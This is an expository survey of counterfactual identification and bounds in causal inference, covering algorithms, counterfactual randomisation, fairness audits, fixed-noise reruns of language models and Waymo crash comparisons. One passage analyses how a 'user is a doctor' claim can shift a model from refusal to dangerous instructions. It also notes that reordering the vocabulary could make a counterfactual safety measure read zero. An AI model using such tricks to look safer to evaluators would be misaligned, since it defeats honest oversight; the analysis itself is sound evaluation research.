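*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) presents a complete algorithm, IDC*, for counterfactual queries. It assumes the analyst has the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the diagram, which is seldom true. A 2019 successor handles path-specific effects, which matter in fairness audits. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) removes the need for every experiment with an algorithm, CTFID, that accepts any combination of observational and experimental data. CTFID also handles nested quantities, such as D(s₁, M(s₀)) in the Berkeley admissions example.

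CTFID fails when a factor has conflicting conditions, for example when a person is a man for one variable and a woman for another, because no observational study or ordinary trial provides data on such a factor. Raghavan and Bareinboim found that some unusual experiments do, so their algorithm, CTFIDU+, does not automatically fail in these cases.

| Algorithm | Queries | Data it accepts |
|---|---|---|
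| IDC* (2008) | Any counterfactual | Results of all possible ordinary experiments |
| CTFID (2021) | Any counterfactual, including nested ones | Any selection of observational and ordinary experimental data |
| CTFIDU+ (2026) | Any counterfactual, including nested ones | The same, plus data from counterfactual randomisation |

A failure from one of the older algorithms therefore shows only that observational data and ordinary trials are not enough to compute the quantity.

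### What would have happened to the treated

Some counterfactual quantities can be computed from ordinary data alone. Shpitser and Pearl (2009), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, discuss a policymaker who is considering closing a job-training programme and wants to know what its graduates would have earned without it. The earnings of the general population are a poor guide, because people who enrol have particular needs and abilities. The same problem arises for P(Y0=1 | A=1), the chance that people who chose a treatment would have done well without it.

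If the records include enough background variables Z to account for all the confounding, no trial is necessary. Shpitser and Pearl show that one can take the success rate of untreated people at each value of Z, and average these rates using the mix of values found among the treated:

P(Y0=1 | A=1) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | A=0, Z=z) × P(Z=z | A=1).

If there is unmeasured confounding, combining a trial with observational records still works, provided that there are only two actions. Everyone in the population would naturally choose either A=0 or A=1, so

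P(Y0=1) = P(Y0=1, A=0) + P(Y0=1, A=1).

The trial gives the left-hand side. People who chose A=0 went untreated, so their recorded outcome is Y0, and the records give the first term on the right as P(A=0, Y=1). Subtracting this term and dividing by the share of people who chose treatment gives

P(Y0=1 | A=1) = [P(Y0=1) − P(A=0, Y=1)] / P(A=1).

In the blood-pressure example, 40% of the population would survive if nobody took the drug. In the records, 29% of people take it, and 32% of the other 71% survive, which is about 22.7% of the population. The remaining 17.3% are people who took the drug and would have survived without it. They make up about 60% of drug-takers, whereas 74% of drug-takers actually survived. The drug therefore raised survival among the people who took it by about 14 percentage points, even though giving it to everyone would lower survival by 15 points.

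The calculation is valid only if the trial and the records describe the same population and taking part in the trial does not itself affect the outcome. The data provide a partial check of these conditions. If the formula gives a result below 0 or above 1, and chance does not explain it, at least one condition is false. With three possible doses, the method fails because the subtraction gives only the combined outcomes of two groups, which cannot be separated.

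### Counterfactual randomisation

In 2015, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl described a way to estimate P(Y0=1 | A=1) by experiment, by finding out what people would choose before assigning them an action at random. Researchers had long assumed that this quantity could only come from a calculation like this. Shpitser and Pearl had written that it was unclear how to design an experiment to estimate such quantities, since nobody can withhold a treatment from people who have already had it.

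Raghavan and Bareinboim illustrate this with an invented addiction programme in which an experienced officer normally decides who receives intensive counselling. In the experiment, the officer writes down an intended decision for each participant, and a random device then makes the actual decision. The officer would send 85% of participants to counselling. Of these, 15% overcome their addiction with counselling, but 65% would do so without it. Of the participants whom the officer would not send, 35% recover without counselling, but 65% would recover with it. The officer should therefore do the opposite of what he or she intends. For the participants whom the officer would send, the formula above gives the same 65% recovery rate without counselling, using an ordinary trial in which 60.5% of people recover without it: (0.605 − 0.15 × 0.35) / 0.85 = 0.65.

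*Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) extends the idea to variables with several effects. Counterfactual randomisation randomly sets the value that some of a variable's effects respond to, while leaving the variable's natural value and its other effects alone. An ordinary trial replaces the natural value, so all the effects respond to the replacement.

Their main example is an audit of an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. The auditors suspect that the system penalises certain car colours, perhaps because colour and speeding were correlated in its training data. Colour C may affect the decision D directly, and may also affect it through the car's speed M, since other drivers and pedestrians might react differently to a red car. Unlabelled obstacles in the road affect the car's speed and can also affect the decision, because they appear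 in the video. The diagram shows this shared cause as a two-headed arrow between M and D.

The direct effect of being red instead of blue is

P(D(red, M(blue))=1) − P(D(blue)=1).

The first term is the chance of a ticket if the system detected a red car but the driver drove as they would have in a blue one. A trial that randomly assigns cars to drivers gives the second term but not the first.

Two imaginary towns, Ashby and Borley, show why. In both, half the roads have hidden obstacles. The system never tickets blue cars, but it tickets red cars that go fast on clear roads or slowly on obstructed ones. Drivers of red cars always drive this way, so all of them get tickets. Drivers of blue cars do the same in Ashby, but in Borley they go slowly on clear roads and fast on obstructed ones.

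If the auditors assign colours at random, they get the same results in both towns. Every red car gets a ticket, no blue car does, and half of the cars of each colour are fast. Assigning speeds as well does not help, because half of the red cars at each speed would then get a ticket in both towns. If the system mistook blue cars for red ones, all of them would get tickets in Ashby and none would in Borley. The direct effect of colour is therefore 1 in Ashby and 0 in Borley, but no ordinary trial of colour and speed can distinguish the towns.

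The auditors can, however, edit the video. They identify the missing term as follows:

1. They take footage of blue cars, recolour the cars red and record how often the system issues a ticket. This gives the chance of a ticket with red pixels, among cars that are really blue.
2. The editing takes place after the drive, so each car's speed in the footage is its natural speed.
3. The cars really were blue, so by the consistency rule their natural speed is M(blue).
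4. The system learns a car's colour only from the pixels, so red pixels affect it exactly as a red car would. The auditors now have P(D(red, M(blue))=1 | C=blue).
5. In the diagram, nothing hidden affects both a car's colour and its speed or the system's decision. People who drive blue cars are therefore representative of all drivers, and the condition C=blue drops out.

The result is P(D(red, M(blue))=1). Subtracting P(D(blue)=1) gives the direct effect.

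Step 4 needs the closest examination. It would fail if, for instance, the system also looked up the car's registered colour from its number plate. Step 5 is easier to do without. If reckless people prefer certain colours, the auditors could assign cars to drivers at random and then recolour the footage. They could also stop at step 4 and report the direct effect for drivers of blue cars, the version used for the Berkeley admissions.

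The technique also lets an experimenter set one variable to two values at once. In another example from *Counterfactual Realizability*, one model screens college applications for admission and another screens them for financial aid. The college wants to avoid cases in which an applicant passes the admissions screen but is refused aid they would have received if they were of another race. If applications reveal race only through the applicant's name, the college can show one name to the admissions model and a different one to the aid model. In 1,000 simulations, Raghavan and Bareinboim trained the models to satisfy fairness measures that need only ordinary experiments. Nearly half of the resulting systems exceeded a 5% threshold on the counterfactual measure. Systems trained on the counterfactual measure nearly always stayed within that threshold.

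### The limit of identification

Some quantities cannot be computed even with unlimited access to such experiments. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that each causal mechanism can act on a given person or case only once. A patient who has taken a drug cannot go back and refuse it. Giving an antidote before trying again would in effect test a different patient, perhaps one who has developed a tolerance.

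A simple check follows from this assumption. As in the first step of the test, one lists the variables in the query together with their counterfactual ancestors. If the same variable appears under two different conditions, no experiment can sample the quantity. Otherwise, an experimenter who could randomise along every arrow separately could sample it. As *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) explains, the experimenter would randomise the inputs and keep only the cases where the random values matched those in the query.

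| Quantity | Variables it requires | Could an experiment sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome of the treated without treatment, P(Y0=1 given A=1) | A, Y0 | Yes |
| First term of the direct effect, P(D(red, M(blue))=1) | M(blue), D(red, m) | Yes |
| Fraction harmed, P(Y0=1, Y1=0) | Y0, Y1 | No, it needs Y twice |
| Probability of necessity, P(Y0=0 given A=1, Y=1) | A, Y, Y0 | No, it needs Y twice |
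| Counterfactual fairness, P(D(s′)=d given s, x) | S, X, X(s′), D(s′) | No, if the attribute affects the features X |

The formula alone does not always show whether a quantity can be computed from data. Suppose the college first used a program to condense each application into a score, and both models saw only the score. The counterfactual measure would then require each applicant's score under two different names, so the experiment with two names would no longer be possible.

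*A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, by Yang and Bareinboim, introduced a class for the quantities that pass this check, called Layer 2.5 because it lies between Layer 2 (doing) and Layer 3 (imagining). Raghavan and Bareinboim's 2026 limit theorem shows that no quantity beyond this class is identifiable. At lower levels, a suitable diagram can sometimes make up for missing data. For example, the front-door formula can be used to compute the result of a policy from records. But no diagram makes the fraction harmed or the probability of necessity computable, even if the analyst has data from every possible counterfactual randomisation.

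The test splits a query into factors, and two versions of the same variable, such as Y0 and Y1, always fall in the same factor. Each mechanism acts only once per person, so no dataset contains both versions for the same person, and the test never finds a match for that factor.

Raghavan and Bareinboim describe the result as a duality: a quantity is identifiable from some combination of observational and experimental data if and only if experiments could in principle sample it. The data an analyst has may not be the combination required. For example, an auditor who has only ordinary trials cannot calculate the direct effect of car colour, even though an experiment could sample it. An analyst may also be able to calculate a quantity, such as the outcome of the treated, without running the experiment that would sample it.

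The theorem covers only assumptions that a diagram can express. An analyst who assumes more, for instance that a drug never harms anyone, can compute some quantities that the theorem rules out. The theorem also doesn't account for copying a system's background noise and rerunning the system with it, which is impossible with patients but often possible with software.

### When the test fails

If a quantity is not identifiable, the data may still confine it to a useful range. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) gives a general method for finding sharp bounds when the observed variables have finitely many values. It proves that one can replace the hidden causes, however complicated, with a finite number of types without changing the range of possible answers. With two actions, two outcomes and unmeasured confounding,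 eight types are enough, one for each combination of the four response types and the two actions a person might naturally choose. A computer then searches for the lowest and highest values of the query among the mixtures of types that reproduce the data. This search can take exponentially long in large diagrams, so the paper also gives a faster approximation based on random sampling.

For some quantities, the two bounds are equal. Suppose that 100 people receive counselling for addiction, and that the method described earlier shows that 65 of them would have recovered without it. We want to know what share of those who did not recover would have recovered without counselling. This share is beyond the limit, because it combines each person's actual outcome with the same person's outcome without counselling. But if none of the 100 recovered, the answer is exactly 65%, because those who did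 not recover are then everyone who received counselling.

If one of the 100 recovered, we would not know whether that person was among the 65, so the share would lie between 64/99 and 65/99, or roughly 65% to 66%. With 15 recoveries, as in Raghavan and Bareinboim's example, it would lie between 50/85 and 65/85, or 59% to 76%. The quantity fails the test in all three cases because no formula gives its value for every possible set of figures, but the failure would matter much in practice only in the last case.

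## Rerunning software to observe both outcomes

Software is an exception to Raghavan and Bareinboim's assumption that each causal mechanism acts on a given case only once. A program that behaves randomly usually takes its random numbers from a generator, which computes them from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who stores the seed can rerun the program with the same random numbers and a different input.

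Suppose a developer wants to know whether new standing instructions make any of a chatbot's replies unsafe. The developer can run the chatbot with the same 1,000 seeds under the old and new instructions, then count the pairs in which the old reply was safe and the new one was not. Dividing that count by 1,000 estimates P(Y0=1, Y1=0), which a trial on patients can usually only bound. The remaining error is sampling error, which shrinks as the developer adds seeds. The developer must control everything else that affects a run, such as the version of the model and the contents of any web page it reads.

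A simulator extends this to a whole modelled environment. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) uses one to find which simulated crashes a driverless car could have avoided. After a crash, the method restarts the simulation one reaction time earlier with a modified driving policy and checks whether the crash still happens. The method doesn't restart much earlier because the car might follow a completely different path and never reach the dangerous situation.

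### Holding a language model's noise fixed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its neural network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) ask how a text would have continued if one of its tokens had been different.

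Reusing the seed is not enough to answer this. If we change the tenth token of a reply and have the model continue from there, the random number generator restarts its sequence, so the eleventh token receives the random numbers that originally produced the first. Chatzi and colleagues therefore record the generator's state at each step and restore the matching state for each new token. This adds almost no overhead, since each state is only a few integers.

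Their sampler uses the Gumbel-max method, which adds random noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which makes the chance of picking each token equal to its original probability.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They generated answers to 2,000 questions, then replaced one token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half. Each time, they regenerated the text after the replaced token. Across the resulting 4,000 texts for each model, reusing the original noise kept the wording closer to the original than drawing fresh noise did. Small edits could still have large effects. In one story, changing a sea captain's name from Lyra to Maeve left the next sentence intact,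 but she ended the story reunited with a lost lover instead of losing everyone she loved.

They also used Llama 3 to generate census records for 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex while keeping the noise fixed. Most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income if they had been men, even though the original men and women had identical median incomes. An auditor could have found the average effect by rerunning the records with fresh noise, because an average difference does not depend on how outcomes are paired. Keeping the noise fixed is necessary only for claims about how many individuals would have gained or lost.

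Often nobody has stored the generator's state. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, work backwards from the text to noise that could have produced it:

1. For each position in the text, draw a total score for the token that actually appears there.
2. Draw scores for all the other tokens, allowing only values below the winner's.
3. Subtract the model's own contribution from each score, which leaves the noise.
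4. Run an edited version of the model with that noise.

Many different noise values can produce the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a distribution of alternative texts, not the single text that the original noise would have produced.

Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of editing a model. They edited GPT2-XL, an older model, to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and in a separate edit moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand. They started 500 texts with the opening words of random Wikipedia sentences, few of which concerned museums or koalas. An ideal edit would have left these texts unchanged, but the edited models' versions differed from the originals by 10–15% in edit distance. When the original sentences placed the Louvre in Paris, only 54.6% of the counterfactual versions moved it to Rome. Some versions also changed other details, such as the museum's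 founding, which went from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108 in one text.

Later work applies the technique to longer tasks. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) steers the noise to rewrite students' work so that it would get a different mark on one criterion, such as wording, while staying close to the original. With both Llama-3 and Qwen3, this method tended to reach the intended mark more reliably than the other methods tested, with little loss of similarity. On wording, however, showing Qwen3 some examples produced rewrites closer to the originals.

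### Comparing models with the same noise

Random sampling also complicates comparisons between models. Two identical copies of a model will answer some questions differently, and an evaluator may need many runs to establish that neither is better. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes "coupled" generation, in which the models receive the same random noise at each step, so identical copies always agree. Coupling changes which answers the models give together, but not how often each model gives a particular answer.

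Let R and R′ be two models' scores on a question. Coupling leaves the average of R − R′ unchanged, but its variance satisfies

variance with independent noise = variance with shared noise + 2 × covariance of R and R′ with shared noise.

If the models tend to succeed and fail on the same runs, the covariance of their scores is positive and the evaluator needs fewer samples. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in computer science. With coupling, they needed 40% fewer samples to reach an error of about 0.034. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, but there was none for very different models, whose scores were almost uncorrelated.

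Coupling can affect the conclusion when the measure combines two models' answers, as a win rate does. In an example from the same paper, three models each answer two questions, each of which has a preferred answer and a worse one. A model wins a comparison with another if only it gives the preferred answer.

| Model | Preferred answer, question 1 | Preferred answer, question 2 | Average win rate, independent noise | Average win rate, shared noise |
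|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 40% | 100% | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| m2 | 48% | 90% | 0.15675 | 0.0225 |
| m3 | 50% | 89% | 0.16225 | 0.0300 |

m1 ranks last with independent noise and first with shared noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that a model's apparent lead in existing rankings may therefore be due to randomness. In this example, though, m1's rank changes because a win rate doesn't count losses. Subtracting each model's losses from its wins puts m1 first, m3 second and m2 last with either kind of noise.

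The effect also appeared in an experiment with 500 real user questions and GPT-4o as the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first place with independent noise, but only the original ranked first with shared noise.

### How the sampler changes the answer

A rerun shows what a particular program would have done, and the sampler is part of that program. Suppose that tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under one prompt, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 under another. If the model received the first prompt and produced A, the token it would have produced under the second depends on the sampler.

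One common sampler, inverse sampling, divides the line from 0 to 1 into a segment for each token, with lengths equal to the probabilities. It then draws a random number and picks the token whose segment contains it. If the segments are in the order A, B, C, then A covers 0 to 0.5 under the first prompt. The sampler picked A, so the number drawn must lie in that range. Under the second prompt, A covers 0 to 0.3 and B covers 0.3 to 0.8, so the same number would have given A with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and B with probability 0.4.

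With the order B, C, A, the number drawn must lie between 0.5 and 1. Under the second prompt, C covers 0.5 to 0.7 and A covers 0.7 to 1, so the alternative to A is now C.

The calculation for Gumbel-max is longer, but it is easier if we treat the sampling as a race. Each token gets an independent random time E from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the token with the smallest E divided by its probability wins. Token A wins under the first prompt and C under the second if E_C is between 0.4 × E_A and 0.67 × E_A, and E_B is more than 2.5 × E_C. This has probability 1/30. We divide by 0.5, the probability of A under the first prompt, to get the probability of C under the second prompt given A under the first, which is about 0.07. A similar calculation gives 0.6 for A, which leaves about 0.33 for B.

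| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse sampling, order A, B, C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Inverse sampling, order B, C, A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Fresh noise, any sampler | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

All three samplers produce the same output frequencies under each prompt, so no number of ordinary outputs would show which one is in use. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, gave an earlier example in which reordering the categories changed the counterfactual outcome with certainty from one category to another. They proposed a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude unnatural answers. Under this condition, the outcome should not switch to an alternative unless that alternative has become more likely relative to the original outcome. Gumbel-max always meets the condition, but both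 versions of inverse sampling also meet it for the two prompts above, so it does not single out one of the three samplers here. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) treats Gumbel-max as one of many ways to pair the outcomes.

An investigator can look up which mechanism a piece of software used, which isn't possible with a patient. Corvelo Benz and colleagues report that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, is a form of Gumbel-max. An investigator who substitutes a different sampler is describing a different system from the one that produced the original output.

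It is less clear whether a safety verdict should depend on this. Suppose that A is a refusal, B is harmless advice and C is the start of dangerous instructions, and that the second prompt adds a claim that the user is a doctor. The model gives dangerous instructions in 20% of runs with or without the claim. The share of runs in which the claim turns a safe reply into a dangerous one is 0 with the order A, B, C, about 3% with Gumbel-max and 20% with the order B, C, A. A company could therefore reduce this share from 20% to 0 by reordering its vocabulary, without changing how often the model gives dangerous instructions.

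The frequency of dangerous replies is a better basis for approving a system or choosing between prompts than counterfactual harm to particular users. This holds even if particular users really would have been safe without the claim, just as particular patients would have lived without a drug. A doctor can test for an allergy before prescribing because it is a lasting trait, but a seed is usually drawn afresh for each reply, so nobody can use it to decide which users should avoid the claim. In an inquiry into one incident, the rerun is relevant evidence if it uses the deployed sampler and the stored noise. If another sampler with the same frequencies would reverse the finding, investigators should say so.

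Reruns can also make a system look more consistent than it is. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that Gumbel-max counterfactuals always raise the probability of the token the model actually produced. In the example, A has a probability of 0.6 when the noise stays the same, but only 0.3 in a new conversation.

### What the seed leaves out

Fixing the seed controls the software's randomness, but not the randomness in how users, patients or markets behave. If a chatbot told someone to ignore a chest pain, a rerun could show that the chatbot would have recommended a hospital under different instructions, but not whether the person would have gone or the hospital would have saved them. Answering those questions requires the same assumptions or bounds as any other counterfactual question about people.

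Replacing the outside world with a model makes the rerun possible, but the result then depends on how accurate the model is. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers a language-model agent that takes actions, receives feedback from its environment and writes a report. To estimate what the report would have contained after a different request, the method needs causal models of both the agent and the environment. If the model gets the environment's response wrong, replaying the agent's noise exactly will not correct the error.

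Much can depend on such a model in the case of driverless cars. When a human safety driver takes over from a Waymo car, the company can simulate what the car would have done by itself over the next few seconds. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that these simulations use the recorded behaviour of everyone on the road up to the takeover, then predict how other people would have reacted. The paper describes its simulations of human behaviour as still under refinement.

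Comparing the software with a human driver requires a further assumption. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a model. Waymo's published benchmark for attentive driving is NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), which Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes as an ideal human state. Waymo's statement about the crash does not name the model used.

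Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, disputed the comparison in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). He argued that a careful, competent driver would have adjusted to the chaotic school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives some support to the idea that there were warning signs. The child came out of a queue of five vehicles, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph school zone. Waymo's default action is to brake attentively once the child appears. Koopman's also includes the earlier choice of speed and route, and replaying the car's software cannot settle which default to use.

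The same choice limits larger studies. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), all at Waymo, ran the company's software and the NIEON model in simulations of real fatal crashes. In 16 dangerous situations, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%. The researchers distinguish avoiding danger from responding well to it. This comparison measures only the response, so it cannot show whether a more cautious human would have avoided the danger.

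## Bounding the share of people harmed

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so an analyst can usually estimate only a range for the share of people the drug harms. The range is sometimes narrow enough to act on. It can even exclude zero, which proves that the drug harms some people even though it raises the average survival rate. The width of the range depends largely on what the analyst knows beyond the two survival rates from a trial.

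### Bounds from a trial alone

Suppose again that 50% of patients survive without treatment and 80% survive with it. Let h be the fraction harmed, P(Y0=1, Y1=0). The patients who would survive untreated are either "always well" or "harmed", so the "always well" share is 0.5 − h. The trial's figures then fix the other two shares:

- Helped: 0.8 − (0.5 − h) = 0.3 + h
- Never well: 0.2 − h

No share can be negative, so h must lie between 0 and 0.2. Every value in that range gives four valid shares that reproduce the trial's results, so these bounds are sharp. Treatment 1 (h = 0) and treatment 2 (h = 0.1) are two of the possibilities.

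The same steps with other survival rates give

max(0, P(Y0=1) − P(Y1=1)) ≤ P(Y0=1, Y1=0) ≤ min(P(Y0=1), P(Y1=0)).

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound is above zero only if the treatment makes the average outcome worse. The upper bound holds because every harmed patient would survive without treatment and die with it, so the share harmed cannot exceed either the share who would survive without treatment or the share who would die with it.

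The distance between the bounds equals the smallest of four probabilities: survival and death without treatment, and survival and death with it. The range is narrow whenever survival or death is rare, either with or without treatment. If only one treated patient in a thousand dies, the treatment harms at most one in a thousand. The range is widest, from 0 to 0.5, when half of patients survive with treatment and half survive without it, as in the example of patient S.

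After a treated patient has died, people want to know how likely it is that this patient would have lived without the drug. Dividing the upper bound by P(Y1=0) gives

P(Y0=1 | Y1=0) ≤ min(1, P(Y0=1) / P(Y1=0)).

With survival rates of 50% untreated and 80% on the drug, the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The limit would be useful if, say, only 10% of patients survived untreated and 40% died on the drug. At most a quarter of the patients who died on the drug would then have lived without it.

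In an appendix, Richens and colleagues write this ratio upside down, as P(Y1=0)/P(Y0=1). This would cap the probability at 0.4 in the present example, but the true value in their own model of treatment 2 is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The error matters because they suggest using the upper bound in place of the unknown harm when choosing an action, which is safe only if the bound is not too low.

### Dividing patients into groups

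A trial usually records other facts about patients besides whether they survived. Suppose half of the patients carry a genetic marker, and the drug lowers survival among carriers but raises it among everyone else, with the overall survival rates still 50% and 80%. We can calculate bounds for each group and then average them.

| Group | Survival untreated | Survival treated | Lower bound | Upper bound |
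|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 90% | 70% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Non-carriers | 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.1 |
| All patients | 50% | 80% | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The drug now certainly harms at least 10% of patients. Treatment 1, which harms nobody, could not have produced these figures.

A different characteristic might reduce the upper bound instead. If survival were 90% with or without the drug in one half of the patients, and the drug raised it from 10% to 70% in the other, the overall rates would again be 50% and 80%. But only 10% of the first half would die when treated, and only 10% of the second half would survive untreated, so the drug could harm at most 10% of either half. The bounds would be 0 and 0.1. Dividing patients by characteristics they had before treatment never widens the range between the bounds.

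Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, extends this to all the baseline features in a dataset, including continuous ones such as age. Let μ0(X) and μ1(X) be the chances that a person with features X does well without and with the treatment. Then

average of max(0, μ0(X) − μ1(X)) ≤ P(Y0=1, Y1=0) ≤ average of min(μ0(X), 1 − μ1(X)).

He proves that these bounds are sharp. They also apply to observational data if the features account for all the confounding. The lower and upper bounds are equal only if, for almost everyone, the features predict the outcome with certainty under at least one of the actions. In one of his simulations, the range shrinks from 0–0.5 to the single value 0.25 as seven features become better predictors.

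However, using many features can make the estimated lower bound too high. For example, a drug might have no effect, with half of the patients surviving whether or not they take it. An analyst divides 10,000 patients into 100 groups, each with 50 treated and 50 untreated people. By chance alone, survival will look lower with treatment in about half of the groups, and the estimated difference in each group will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Averaging the apparent losses over all 100 groups, counting groups without a loss as zero, gives a lower bound of about 4%, although the drug harms nobody.

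Kallus avoids this by using one part of the data to predict which people lose from the treatment and another part to measure their loss. In a randomised trial, a poor prediction makes the lower bound too low instead of too high. The sharp lower bound is the total loss among everyone whose features imply a loss, and no other group selected by features can have a larger total loss.

Kallus applied the method to a large French experiment that gave unemployed people either standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. A good outcome meant finding work within six months. Replacing private with public counselling would slightly raise the employment rate, so the trial's averages alone give a lower bound of zero on the share of people harmed. When he included the participants' characteristics, the lower bound and its entire 95% confidence interval were above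 zero, so some people who would have found work under the private programme would stay unemployed after the switch. He found the same for a move from standard benefits to either kind of counselling.

The characteristics did not predict employment well, so the ranges remained wide. In Kallus's charts, the lower bounds are at most a few per cent and the upper bounds are roughly a quarter. A policymaker would learn that the switch hurts somebody, but not whether that is one person in fifty or one in four. The policymaker also could not list the people harmed. Kallus suggests starting with those whose characteristics predict a loss.

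### Adding records of what people choose

Records of what people do outside a trial can narrow the range further, even if they are confounded. Suppose that the drug is on sale, and that the population divides as follows:

| | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Did not take it | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When people can choose whether to take the drug, 45% of them survive overall. According to the trial, 50% would survive if nobody took it, so letting people choose lowers survival by 5 percentage points. People who don't take the drug have the same outcome whether or not it is on sale. Therefore, at least 5% of the population must be people who die because they took the drug.

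Jin Tian and Judea Pearl derived general bounds of this kind in 2000. Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, restate them for the share of people helped, and swapping the two actions gives the share harmed. The lower bound is the largest of these four numbers:

- 0
- P(Y0=1) − P(Y1=1) = 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3
- P(Y=1) − P(Y1=1) = 0.45 − 0.8 = −0.35
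- P(Y0=1) − P(Y=1) = 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05

The upper bound is the smallest of these:

- P(Y0=1) = 0.5
- P(Y1=0) = 0.2
- P(A=1, Y=0) + P(A=0, Y=1) = 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25
- P(Y0=1) − P(Y1=1) + P(A=1, Y=1) + P(A=0, Y=0) = 0.5 − 0.8 + 0.35 + 0.40 = 0.45

The fraction harmed is therefore between 0.05 and 0.2.

These formulas treat a person's natural choice as one more characteristic, like the genetic marker. The formula for the outcome of the treated, given earlier, shows that 80% of the people who chose the drug would have survived without it, while 70% of them actually survived. Among the people who did not choose it, the drug would have raised survival from 20% to 90%. The Fréchet bounds on the share harmed are 0.1 to 0.3 for the choosers and 0 to 0.1 for the others. Each group is half of the population, so averaging gives population bounds of 0.05 to 0.2. The lower bound of 0.05 is the choosers'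 average loss, 0.8 − 0.7, multiplied by their share of the population.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, prove that such records raise the lower bound only if the treatment's average effect has opposite signs among those who choose it and those who do not. Shu and Li (2026) note in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* that the records add nothing if people's choices are unrelated to how they would respond. The records therefore help only when there is confounding, which also makes observational data misleading about average effects.

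The calculation assumes that the trial and the records describe the same population, and its result can be wrong if they differ even slightly. If the trial enrolled slightly healthier people than the wider population, of whom only 45% would survive untreated, the lower bound would fall from 0.05 to 0. An analyst who reports a positive lower bound from combined data should therefore state how large a difference between the two populations would reduce it to 0.

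### The dispute over whether counterfactuals are needed

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl argue that results like this one make counterfactual reasoning vital for medical decisions. In their invented example, a drug for a deadly disease reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points in a trial. From the trial alone, the lower bound on the share of men whom the drug would kill is 0%. Adding records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug raises that bound to 21%. They conclude that an analyst who considered only average effects would fail to see that the drug is dangerous.

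In 2023, Sarvet and Stensrud contrasted counterfactual harm with the interventionist definition described earlier, which they applied to patients with the same known characteristics. They advocated neither definition, but warned that policies designed to limit counterfactual harm will generally lead to more deaths, because such policies sometimes rule out the treatment with the best survival rate.

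In reply, Mueller and Pearl strongly objected to the idea that a rational decision-maker could ignore counterfactuals. They compared counterfactuals to imaginary numbers, which nobody can measure but which they consider essential even for calculations about real quantities.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answered that the comparison was uneven. Mueller and Pearl had used both the trial and the records in the counterfactual analysis, but only the trial in the interventionist one. With both sources, an interventionist can calculate the drug's average effect separately for men who would and would not choose it:

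| Men's own choice | Share of men | Deaths untreated | Deaths treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would take the drug | 70% | 100% | 30% |
| Would decline it | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| All men | 100% | 79% | 51% |

An ordinary comparison of death rates shows that the drug kills 70% of the men who would decline it, or 21% of all men. The interventionist analysis therefore finds the same harm and also shows which men should avoid the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that the example is strange because every man avoids a choice that would certainly kill him. Without such certainties, the data would give a range instead of exactly 21%.

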